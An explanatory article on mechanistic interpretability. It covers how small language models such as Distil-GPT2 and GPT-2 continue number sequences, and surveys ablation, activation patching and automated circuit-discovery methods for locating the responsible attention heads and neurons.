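# How small language models count and continue sequences, and how to find the components responsible

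## Language models, number tokens and circuits

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a score to every possible next piece of text. Given the prompt " 147 148 149", even a small, old model scores " 150" highest. The model learned to do this from ordinary text, without anyone programming a counting rule, and the ability is stored somewhere among its tens of millions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and counting is a convenient test case because the correct answer is always clear.

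Predicting " 150" takes at least three steps. The network has to detect that the numbers form an ordered sequence, since a " 149" in a price or an address could precede almost anything. It then has to locate the latest number and output its successor. A trained network may not keep these steps separate. Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, found a small set of components responsible for most of a six-layer model's counting, but only hints of an additional set that detects the sequence. The meaning of "component" depends on how a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, processes text.

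### Number tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, and the transformer receives a list of their index numbers rather than the characters. The tokenizer of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses byte pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so common strings become single tokens. A preceding space counts as part of the string, so " 149" and "149" are different tokens. Teplica reports that, with the space, every integer from " 0" to " 361" is a single token, while " 362" is split into " 36" and "2". This boundary has no mathematical meaning and comes from the text used to train the tokenizer. It is useful because the model needs only one prediction to continue a sequence with a number up to 361.

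Other tokenizers change the task. The tokenizer of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of models, splits all numbers into individual digits (*Llama 2*, 2023). After "147 148 149", the model has to produce "1", "5" and "0" one after another. It can copy the "1", but the "5" depends on the last digit of 149 because of the carry. A component that turns " 149" into " 150" in one step would not work here, because 149 is not a single token.

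OpenAI's later tokenizer, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, splits long numbers from left to right into chunks of three digits, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024). *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports the same scheme for Llama-3 and criticises GPT-2's irregular splitting, which makes it harder to line up digits of equal place value. Current tokenizers still differ, and *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) finds single digits in Qwen but groups of up to three in Phi-4. A result about counting in GPT-2 may therefore fail to carry over to another model because of the tokenizer rather than the layers.

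Each index then selects one row from a table of vectors called the embedding. In GPT-2 small, each row holds 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The prompt is now three vectors, one for each position. The index of " 149" doesn't show that 149 is one more than 148, so any such relation has to come from the trained values in the embedding and the later layers.

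### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the framework that most later work on counting relies on. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding. Every layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. These components read the residual stream and add their outputs to it. Because they only add, a later component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding its negative.

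For a model with $L$ layers, the final vector at a position is therefore a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in this form:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer.

**Attention heads.** The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, where the token is " 149". At the start, that vector contains nothing about " 147" or " 148". Only attention moves information between positions, so the network can't distinguish a sequence from a lone number unless at least one head moves information about the earlier numbers to the last position.

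A head does two things, and Elhage and colleagues stress that they are separable. It computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, which fixes how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. In the field's shorthand this is where the head "looks" or what it "attends to". A mask keeps it from taking anything from later positions, and the weights for each $i$ sum to one. Then it passes the vectors it has gathered through a fixed linear map and adds the result at position $i$:

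$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's OV map (for "output" and "value"), and $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the head receives it. Once the attention weights are fixed, the OV map alone determines what a given source token contributes.

If a head puts nearly all its weight on " 149", its effect depends on its OV map. If the map copies, the head raises the score of " 149". If the map takes a number to the next one, the head raises the score of " 150". Researchers have found heads of this second kind and call them successor heads. A different head might put its weight on " 148" and so convey that the previous number was one lower. The architecture allows all of these behaviors, and experiments are needed to find out which ones occur in a particular model.

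The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. For efficiency, ordinary code instead joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two calculations are equivalent. This is why "head 4.1" (layer 4, head 1, both counted from 0) can be treated as a unit with its own contribution.

**MLP neurons.** The MLP works on each position separately:

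$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2 \, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of that row with the incoming vector, adds a constant, and passes the result through the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get its activation. It then adds its column of $W_2$, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 9 could push the prediction towards numbers ending in 0. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small.

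As a rule of thumb, attention moves information and MLPs transform it. Barez and colleagues describe roughly this division, qualifying it with "primarily" and "often". MLPs have been harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models and called this a major weakness of the work.

### From vector to prediction

The output layer stores one vector for every token in the vocabulary. It takes the dot product of each vector with the final residual stream to get a raw score for that token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The model predicts " 150" if that token has the largest logit.

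In Distil-GPT2 the output layer reuses the embedding table. This has an odd consequence, which Teplica points out: if the attention and MLP layers added nothing, the vector for " 149" would in general match itself best, and the model would repeat its input. Something in between has to do the work of moving from one number to the next. (There are exceptions, mostly very rare tokens whose near neighbours have longer vectors.)

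A model with separate tables for input and output could store the fact that " 150" tends to follow " 149" without having any layers. Elhage and colleagues show that the best such a "zero-layer" model can do is reproduce the frequencies of adjacent token pairs. It could produce a successor but not detect a sequence, because it would give " 150" the same score after " 147 148 149" as after "turn to page 149".

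Because the final vector is a sum and a dot product distributes over sums, the score also splits into parts. Write $u_{150}$ and $u_{149}$ for the output vectors of the two tokens and $o_c$ for what component $c$ wrote at the last position. Leaving aside constant bias terms,

$$\text{logit}(150) - \text{logit}(149) = \sum_c \left( u_{150} - u_{149} \right) \cdot o_c$$

where $c$ runs over the embedding, every head and every neuron. A head with a large positive term favours the successor over a repetition. This sum is what makes it reasonable to divide a model's performance among its parts in the first place; a network whose layers each replaced the previous layer's output would offer no such bookkeeping.

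Transformers rescale the residual stream before reading from it, a step called layer normalisation, and the size of the rescaling depends on the whole vector. For a fixed input, the rescaling is a constant factor and each component's share of the output holds, but altering a component shifts the shares.

A more serious limitation is that the sum includes only each component's direct contribution to the prediction. Suppose a head in layer 2 carries a number to the last position, and a neuron in layer 4 uses it to compute the successor. The head's term in the sum may be close to zero even though the answer depends on the head. Detecting such indirect effects requires ablation, which means replacing the head's output, running the rest of the model again and measuring the change in the prediction.

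### Circuits, narrow tasks and small models

When a few components perform most of a task, they form a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to some behaviour. The nodes are the model's components (or finer units inside them), and the edges are the paths along which information flows. Elhage and colleagues also use "circuit" for each of the two halves of a single head, so an "OV circuit" in the literature is a head's OV map together with the embedding and output tables.

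Researchers define the behaviour with a set of prompts, then look for the smallest set of components that is enough to recover the model's performance on those prompts. A circuit is therefore specific to a dataset as well as to a model. The components that suffice for runs of consecutive integers may not suffice for months, or for a numbered list with text between the numbers, so calling them "the counting circuit" goes beyond what the experiment tested. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe circuits as subnetworks "responsible for specific behaviors". This common phrase is ambiguous, because a set of heads may be sufficient for a task without being necessary for it, if other heads can do the same job.

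Narrow tasks suit this kind of search. A run of consecutive integers has exactly one correct continuation, so scoring takes no judgement. A few lines of code can generate any number of prompts, in matched versions that differ only in the numbers. Teplica notes that web text is full of numbered lists, tables with numbered rows and progress indicator output, so learning the task well would have helped the model predict its training text.

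Small models are well suited to circuit finding because the number of possible head combinations grows quickly with the number of heads. Distil-GPT2 has 72 attention heads, so testing each alone takes 72 experiments and testing every pair takes 2,556. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which make over half a million pairs. Even in Distil-GPT2, there are about 156 million ways to choose six heads, too many to test them all. Teplica instead added and removed heads by trial and error, which is tractable in a model this small. Elhage and colleagues started with even smaller models, of at most two layers, hoping to find patterns that would recur in large ones.

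Under the universality hypothesis, similar networks trained on similar data should form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí warn that if this is false, each model needs a fresh investigation and the whole effort is nearly hopeless. That may be too pessimistic, since a method can work on a new model even when a particular circuit is not found there. Still, the concern explains why researchers have repeated counting experiments on models beyond the first one they studied.

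### Three meanings of "counting"

Papers on counting in language models do not all study the same thing, and their results are easy to mix up.

The task in the opening example is to continue a number sequence. The context contains several items in order, and the model has to produce the next one.

Incrementing a single item is a different task from continuing a sequence. *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small* studies prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", where the word "tomorrow" indicates that the answer is the next day and there is no sequence of days to recognise. A component that matters on these prompts therefore cannot matter because it detects a sequence. Teplica uses "incrementation" differently, to mean predicting $n+1$ at the end of a run of consecutive numbers, which is a form of sequence continuation.

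Counting items, such as the fruits in a list or the occurrences of "r" in a word, is a different problem from continuing a sequence. For " 147 148 149" the count is 3, regardless of the numbers' values. The model has to combine evidence from every position instead of transforming the latest item, so there is no obvious reason why the components that produce " 150" should help.

### The models

Five models recur in the experiments on number sequences. All have public weights, which researchers need if they are to alter a model's internals.

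| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width of residual stream | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil-GPT2 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 768 | 82 million |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 124 million |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 512 | 70 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 | 1.4 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 7 billion |

The shapes of the two GPT-2 models come from *Pretrained models*, a list kept by Hugging Face, which hosts them. That list gives an older count of 117 million parameters for GPT-2 small; Hugging Face's current model card gives 124 million. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists the dimensions of Llama-2-7B.

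Distil-GPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 small. Its developers trained it to reproduce the larger model's behaviour with half the layers and kept the same tokenizer, as Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* documents. Similar findings in these two models are therefore weaker evidence for universality than similar findings in independently trained models would be.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a research suite of models in eight sizes, all trained on the same public data in the same order. The models use GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer instead of GPT-2's. Only 19 million of Pythia-70M's parameters lie outside the embedding and output tables, so its layers are smaller than its name suggests. Two design choices matter for counting. First, Pythia, unlike GPT-2, has separate input and output tables, so it can take the shortcut of storing that " 150" follows " 149" wherever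 both numbers are single tokens. Second, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel on the same input, so a head can't pass a number to the MLP in its own layer, as it can in GPT-2. The earliest MLP that can use the number is in the next layer.

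## How ablation traces performance to components

Most of what researchers know about counting in these models comes from ablation, which replaces a component's output without changing the weights. Researchers carry out ablation in different ways and can reach opposite conclusions about the same head. Much depends on what they replace the output with, a choice that readers easily overlook.

### What replaces the missing output

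Write $o_c(x)$ for the vector that component $c$ adds to the residual stream on prompt $x$, and $\tilde{o}_c$ for its replacement. The common replacements are

$$\text{zero: } \tilde{o}_c = 0 \qquad \text{mean: } \tilde{o}_c = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} o_c(x') \qquad \text{resample: } \tilde{o}_c = o_c(x') \text{ for some } x' \in D$$

where $D$ is the replacement data, a set of prompts that the researcher chooses. The difference is easier to see after splitting the output into its average over $D$ and a remainder that varies with the prompt, $o_c(x) = \mu_c + \delta_c(x)$. Zero ablation deletes both parts. Mean ablation deletes $\delta_c(x)$ and leaves $\mu_c$ in place. Resample ablation also leaves $\mu_c$, but swaps $\delta_c(x)$ for the remainder from another prompt.

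Deleting $\mu_c$, the component's average output, can do damage unrelated to the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Zero-ablating a head that adds the same vector to every prompt could therefore ruin the prediction, even though the head contributes no information about numbers.

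Mean ablation has a different weakness. The average of a head's outputs on a hundred different numbers may be a vector that the head never produces on any of them, and later layers were not trained on such inputs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling because its replacement is always a real output. But resampling adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. For example, if $x'$ ends in " 211", the head may now promote " 212".

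No single replacement for a component's output works best in every case. Conmy and colleagues also tested tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. Their search recovered it perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly when it used outputs from other inputs as replacements.

For counting, the choice of $D$ may matter more than the choice between mean and resample ablation. If $D$ consists of other runs of consecutive integers, the numbers rise by one in every prompt, so $\mu_c$ contains that information and the ablation doesn't remove it. A head that only signals "this is a sequence" would then appear useless. If $D$ contains shuffled numbers instead, the ablation removes the signal and shows that the head matters.

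Wang and colleagues faced this problem because every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging activations over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

Gould, Ho and colleagues compared two sets of replacement data in their study of the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". One set kept the frame and changed only the day ("If today is house, tomorrow is"). The other scrambled nearly everything ("If dog is tree, her is"). When the replacement data kept the frame, five heads were enough to do much of the task after the researchers ablated all the others. With the scrambled prompts, those five did not work well until the researchers added a head that copies the day. A claim that five heads are enough is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement data.

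### Needed or enough

A researcher can ablate a set of components $S$ and leave the rest of the model alone, or keep $S$ and ablate everything else. Removing $S$ tests whether the model needs it; keeping only $S$ tests whether it is enough. Barez and colleagues turn the two tests into scores. With $M$ for average performance on the task and $\bar{S}$ for all components outside $S$,

$$\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})} \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\bar{S} \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

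These scores can disagree even in a model with only two relevant heads. In the invented numbers below, performance is 5.0 when the model succeeds at the task and 0 when it fails. In the "backup pair", either head can produce the next number alone. In the "relay pair", head A carries the latest number to the last position, and head B, in a later layer, converts it to the next number.

| Ablated | Backup pair | Relay pair |
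|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A | 5.0 | 0 |
| B | 5.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the backup pair, each head has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A researcher would conclude that neither head does anything if they removed one at a time, but that a head does the whole job if they kept only that one. In the relay pair, each head has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute these misleading results to the assumption that components are independent, so that removing one has the same effect whatever the others do. Ablating both heads of a backup pair together reveals the redundancy, and the pairwise tests in Distil-GPT2 use this idea.

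Wang and colleagues propose a stricter check that they call completeness. Let $F$ be average performance, $C$ the proposed circuit and $M$ now the whole model. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model should suffer alike when they lose the same parts. Take the backup pair and propose $C = \{A\}$. Without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 5.0, so the check fails.

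Their own circuit of 26 heads did well on sufficiency, achieving 87% of the model's performance. It also looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a targeted search for bad subsets found gaps as large as 3.09, on a scale where the full model scores 3.56, so even one of the most carefully studied circuits in the field seriously failed the completeness test. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

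High necessity is also weak evidence that a head specialises in counting. If every kind of text depends on a head, removing it will damage counting along with everything else. Researchers can guard against this mistake by ablating equally many random heads in the same layers, a matched random control, or by testing the same removal on unrelated tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. Some popular search methods then score below zero on individual tasks, because removing the heads they ranked highest hurt other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

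### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer. The correct-token probability is the softmax probability of that answer, averaged over prompts. The logit difference is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. These measures can differ widely. Wang and colleagues found that on IOI, GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could also follow.

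A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so it keeps changing long after accuracy has reached its ceiling. Take an invented example. The intact model has a logit difference of 5.0 between " 150" and " 149", and after an ablation it is 3.5. The share retained is

$$\frac{3.5}{5.0} = 70\%$$

This circuit fails if the researcher has decided to accept only circuits that retain at least 80%. Accuracy might not change at all, because the odds in favour of " 150" are still about 33 to 1, down from about 148 to 1.

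A plain ratio assumes that a model with nothing left would score zero. That is often false, since mean ablation preserves $\mu_c$ everywhere and the averages may favour one answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, correct for this. They define the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

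where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. If the fully ablated model in the invented example still scored 1.0, the share recovered would be 2.5 out of 4.0, or 62.5%. A percentage in a paper on counting needs to come with its baseline.

The same problem arises with accuracy. Africa (2025) reports in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* that a circuit of 12 heads chooses between "walks" and "walk" with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the full model. Random guessing would score 50%, so the circuit keeps three quarters of the model's advantage over chance. The raw ratio of 65 to 70, about 93%, overstates how much of the model's performance the circuit keeps.

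The logit difference can also miss components that matter for sequences. A head that raises the logits of " 149" and " 150" equally doesn't change the difference between them, so the metric can miss a component that makes the model more likely to predict a number. The probability of the correct token would reflect that effect. The logit difference also has no upper limit, so a circuit can retain more than 100% of the full model's score when the ablation happens to remove heads that push against the right answer. Finally, an average of 3.5 could come from prompts that all score 3.5 or from a mixture of very high scores and outright failures. Reporting accuracy as well is an easy way to distinguish these cases.

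### Patching, paths and direct effects

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. (Some authors use the term for every kind of ablation.) The researcher needs a pair of prompts, $x$ and $x'$, on which the model should behave differently, and can copy in either direction. Write $Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x')$ for the logit difference on $x$ when component $c$ has its output from $x'$:

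$$\text{noising: } Y(x) - Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x') \qquad \text{denoising: } Y(x';\, c \leftarrow x) - Y(x')$$

Noising is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen replacement, and it measures how necessary a component is for the behaviour. Denoising starts from a prompt where the behaviour is absent, gives one component the value it has on the prompt where the behaviour is present, and measures how much of the behaviour returns, so it tests whether that component is sufficient.

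The choice of prompts determines what information a patch can transfer. Suppose $x$ is " 147 148 149" and $x'$ is " 210 211 212". If copying a head's output from $x'$ moves the prediction towards " 213", that head conveys which number came last, or its successor. If $x'$ is instead " 12 86 149", the last number is the same as in $x$, so a patch can only transfer information about the earlier numbers, including whether they form a sequence. The two pairs could identify different heads in the same model.

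Patching a head changes what every later component receives from it. To find out which connection matters, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. Because each component reads a sum, a researcher can alter the message from component $i$ to component $j$ alone by changing one term in what $j$ reads:

$$r_j \;\rightarrow\; r_j - o_i(x) + o_i(x')$$

Every other component that reads the residual stream still receives $o_i(x)$. The researcher then lets $j$ and the layers after it run normally and measures how the answer changes. Wang and colleagues used a slightly looser version, which let the change in $o_i$ travel through the MLPs but not through the other attention heads.

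Working backwards from the output, they first found three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) that directly promote the right name and two that directly oppose it. They then patched the paths into the three promoting heads and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence where those three attend. They repeated this step until they reached the early layers. Single-head ablation would have identified many of the same heads, but not which heads pass information to which others.

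Direct-effect ablation cuts the other way. It changes what a component contributes to the final sum and leaves all later layers exactly as they were in the intact run. Apart from layer normalisation, the effect on the logit difference is

$$\left( u_{150} - u_{149} \right) \cdot \left( o_c(x) - \tilde{o}_c \right)$$

with $u$ for the output vectors, as before. An ordinary ablation gives the total effect, which includes everything that later layers do in response. If the total effect is much larger than the direct one, the component mainly works by feeding others. If it is smaller, something later may be making up for the loss, a phenomenon called self-repair.

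Whether later components are frozen or allowed to respond can reverse the ranking of components. In IOI, some backup heads take over promoting the right name only when the main heads are missing. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later components respond, removing the main heads lowered the logit difference by 0.14, while removing the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they instead held varying sets of later components at their original values, the drops were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. But freezing every eligible later component in an automated search lowered the quality of the circuits on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and helped on only one measure on a third model.

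### Searching for a circuit

All of these operations test a candidate set of components. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so finding a good one requires a search procedure.

The simplest first step is to ablate each head on its own, which takes one evaluation per head. Researchers then often continue by trial and error. Gould and colleagues began with two heads that looked important, found that these two failed when they ablated all the other heads, and added three more from an earlier layer, which they suspected were preparing the input. This approach takes few runs but much judgement, and another researcher might end up with a different set.

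Greedy pruning makes this judgement by a fixed rule. It ablates the heads one at a time, in some order, and leaves a head out permanently if performance stays above a threshold. One pass over GPT-2 small takes 144 evaluations. Testing all remaining heads again after every removal takes at most 10,440, which is still manageable. The search can also run in the other direction, starting from an empty set and adding heads. The work on numerals and months in GPT-2 small uses both directions.

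Greedy rules handle interacting heads badly. With the backup pair, pruning discards whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the testing order. A search that adds one head at a time never finds the relay pair, because neither head helps without the other. Africa, who added heads in order of their individual effects, names such interactions as one possible reason for some poor results. For plural subjects, for example, 23 heads reached 53% accuracy, compared with 88% for the full model.

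Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning of connections rather than heads, in an algorithm they call Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It begins with the full graph $G$ of heads and MLPs and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries every incoming edge in turn, replacing the message along that edge with the one from a corrupted prompt. Let $H$ be the graph so far and $H'$ the graph without the edge. The algorithm drops the edge permanently if

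$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the pruned model's distribution over next tokens has moved from the original, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. Each comparison is with the latest pruned graph, so a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by slightly less than $\tau$ can raise it by nearly $100\tau$ in total.

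On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should produce a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues report that results varied with the metric, the threshold, the corrupted prompts and, in one case, the order in which the algorithm tried the edges. On IOI, it recovered the heads that make the right answer less likely only at very small thresholds, and not at all when the metric was the logit difference.

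Each edge also needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once from a gradient, the slope of the metric with respect to each component's output:

$$Y(x) - Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x') \;\approx\; \left( o_c(x) - o_c(x') \right) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial o_c}$$

Two forward passes supply the outputs and one backward pass supplies every slope, however many components there are. The estimate is good where the metric changes roughly linearly with a component's output, and can be badly wrong where it doesn't. For example (again with invented numbers), suppose a component's output is a single number $z$, equal to 2 on the real prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises with slope 5 until $z = 1$ and then stays flat at 5. Removing the component by changing $z$ from 2 to 0 lowers the logit difference from 5 to 0, but attribution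 patching estimates no effect because the slope at $z = 2$ is zero.

The integrated-gradients version averages the slope at several points on the line between the corrupted and the real values. With five evenly spaced points, two lie on the rising part, so the average slope is 2 and the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$, which is still wrong but far better than nothing. This takes five times as much computation. A variant that interpolates inside the network instead of at the input multiplies the computation by five times the number of layers. The improvement can be large in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports one task on which circuits from plain attribution patching recovered 0.25 of a Qwen model's behaviour and circuits from the integrated version recovered 0.80.

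### How the methods compare

Early comparisons checked whether an algorithm recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that those circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues instead measures how well a method's circuits work. Each method ranks the components, and the benchmark computes faithfulness $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Two summaries follow, with $k$ for the proportion of edges kept:

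$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) goes up with any gain in performance. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is best at zero, where the circuit behaves like the model. These are the 2025 CMD results on IOI for the two smaller models:

| Method | Cost | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | none | 0.75 | 0.72 |
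| Attribution patching, whole components | a few passes | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Same, integrated gradients | about 5 times that | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, edges | a few passes | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, integrated gradients (inputs) | about 5 times that | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact patching, edges | one pass per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The poor scores for whole components are partly an artefact, because including one head counts as including all of its outgoing edges. The exact method's result on Qwen is more surprising, and the method also ranked edges worse than chance in a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. They suggest this may be because its long running time forced them to use fewer prompts. They also note that exact patching tests edges one at a time, so it has the same difficulty with backups and relays as any single ablation.

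Methods have improved since, at least on the benchmark's metrics. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team combined several scoring methods and raised CPR on GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts, and got some of the best CMD scores.

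*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported the top place on the leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns its ranking of components by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, patches the components that currently rank too low to fit in a circuit of that size, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer.

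A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means these circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues list this as a flaw of CPR, and add that the metric gives most of its weight to large circuits.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the leaderboard winner with their own method, which trains a ranking by removing whole sets of heads together. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, $1 - \text{CMD}$ was 9.1 for their circuits and 1.0 for the leaderboard winner's. The leaderboard winner still did better on how early the faithfulness curve rises, so the best method depends on what the circuit is for.

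None of the benchmark's tasks involves continuing a sequence. Its arithmetic prompts come closest, but GPT-2 small cannot do them. For attention heads in a model of that size, the elaborate methods may not be worth the trouble. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that measuring the exact effect of ablating each head took seconds to minutes on their smaller models, which was faster than training a ranking. Training was faster only on Llama-3.1-8B, where it took about 15 minutes and the exact ablations took 97. Averaged over all their tasks, ranking heads by exact single ablations scored 0.64 on damage from removal, and their own method scored 0.65 with one standard setting per model.

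### Ranking MLP neurons

The same procedure works in principle for MLP neurons, but Distil-GPT2 has 18,432 of them and GPT-2 small has 36,864. For each neuron, the researcher replaces its activation $a_i(x)$ with a value $\tilde{a}_i$ (zero, its average, or its value on another prompt), runs the rest of the model, and records the drop in logit difference averaged over the prompts. The researcher then sorts the neurons by that drop.

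There is a shortcut for direct effects. With $w_i$ for the neuron's column of $W_2$, the direct effect of ablating it, again apart from layer normalisation, is

$$\left( a_i(x) - \tilde{a}_i \right) \left( u_{150} - u_{149} \right) \cdot w_i$$

One ordinary run of the model on each prompt gives all the activations, so a researcher can score every neuron without ablation and then confirm the top few hundred by ablating them. This shortcut misses neurons that matter through their effects on later layers. Attribution patching accounts for those effects approximately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., 2026) uses a related method, RelP, to score individual MLP neurons at each token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, with single-neuron patching among its baselines. RelP is a gradient method that changes the rules of the backward pass, and the paper finds that it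 also works for connections between whole heads and MLPs.

Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their effect mixes the helpful ones with those whose removal improves the answer. A signed ranking separates them. For heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the signed ranking did better, with a removal score of 0.64 against 0.56 for the absolute ranking.

Ranking neurons individually still reveals little about how many the model needs. Wang and colleagues found that removing any one MLP layer of GPT-2 small except the first left IOI performance good, but removing all the later layers together made the model unable to do the task. Researchers therefore usually ablate neurons in increasingly large groups, such as the top 10 and then the top 100. They also test the top group by keeping it and ablating the rest of the layer. Each group should be compared with the same number of random neurons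 from the same layers, on prompts not used for the ranking, because it is hard to avoid including some neurons by chance when picking the best few out of 18,432.

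## Counting consecutive numbers in Distil-GPT2

In a University of Chicago XLab project published in August 2023, Teplica studied how Distil-GPT2 continues a run of numbers. The main aim was to see whether a model trained on ordinary text represents numbers periodically, as earlier work had found in tiny networks trained only to add. Finding the components that count was a step towards that aim. The write-up is brief in places where later readers might want more detail.

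### The task and the shared embedding table

Each input is a run of 30 consecutive single-token numbers. Because single tokens only go up to " 361", there are only about 330 such runs, and 1,000 random trials cover most of them. The unmodified model predicted the next number with an accuracy of 0.998 over 1,000 trials, making about two mistakes. It often rates the right number as far more probable than a random wrong one. The difference in log-probability can reach 20, which means odds of nearly 500 million to one.

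Distil-GPT2's shared input and output table would normally just repeat the latest number. Write $e_n$ for the table's vector for the number $n$, and leave aside position vectors and normalisation. For the successor to beat a repetition without any help from the layers, the vectors would have to satisfy

$$e_{n+1} \cdot e_n > e_n \cdot e_n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \|e_{n+1}\| \cos\theta_n > \|e_n\|$$

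where $\theta_n$ is the angle between them. A cosine below 1 means that the successor's vector has to be longer, and this has to hold at every step. Suppose neighbouring numbers had a cosine of 0.95 (an invented figure). Each vector would then need to be over 5% longer than the one before, and after a hundred steps the vectors would be about 169 times as long as at the start.

Teplica shows that such a table is possible in principle, even in two dimensions. If the vectors lie along a spiral and get longer at the right rate along it, each one has its largest dot product with its successor. But the effect is delicate, and Teplica thinks it is unlikely in a real model.

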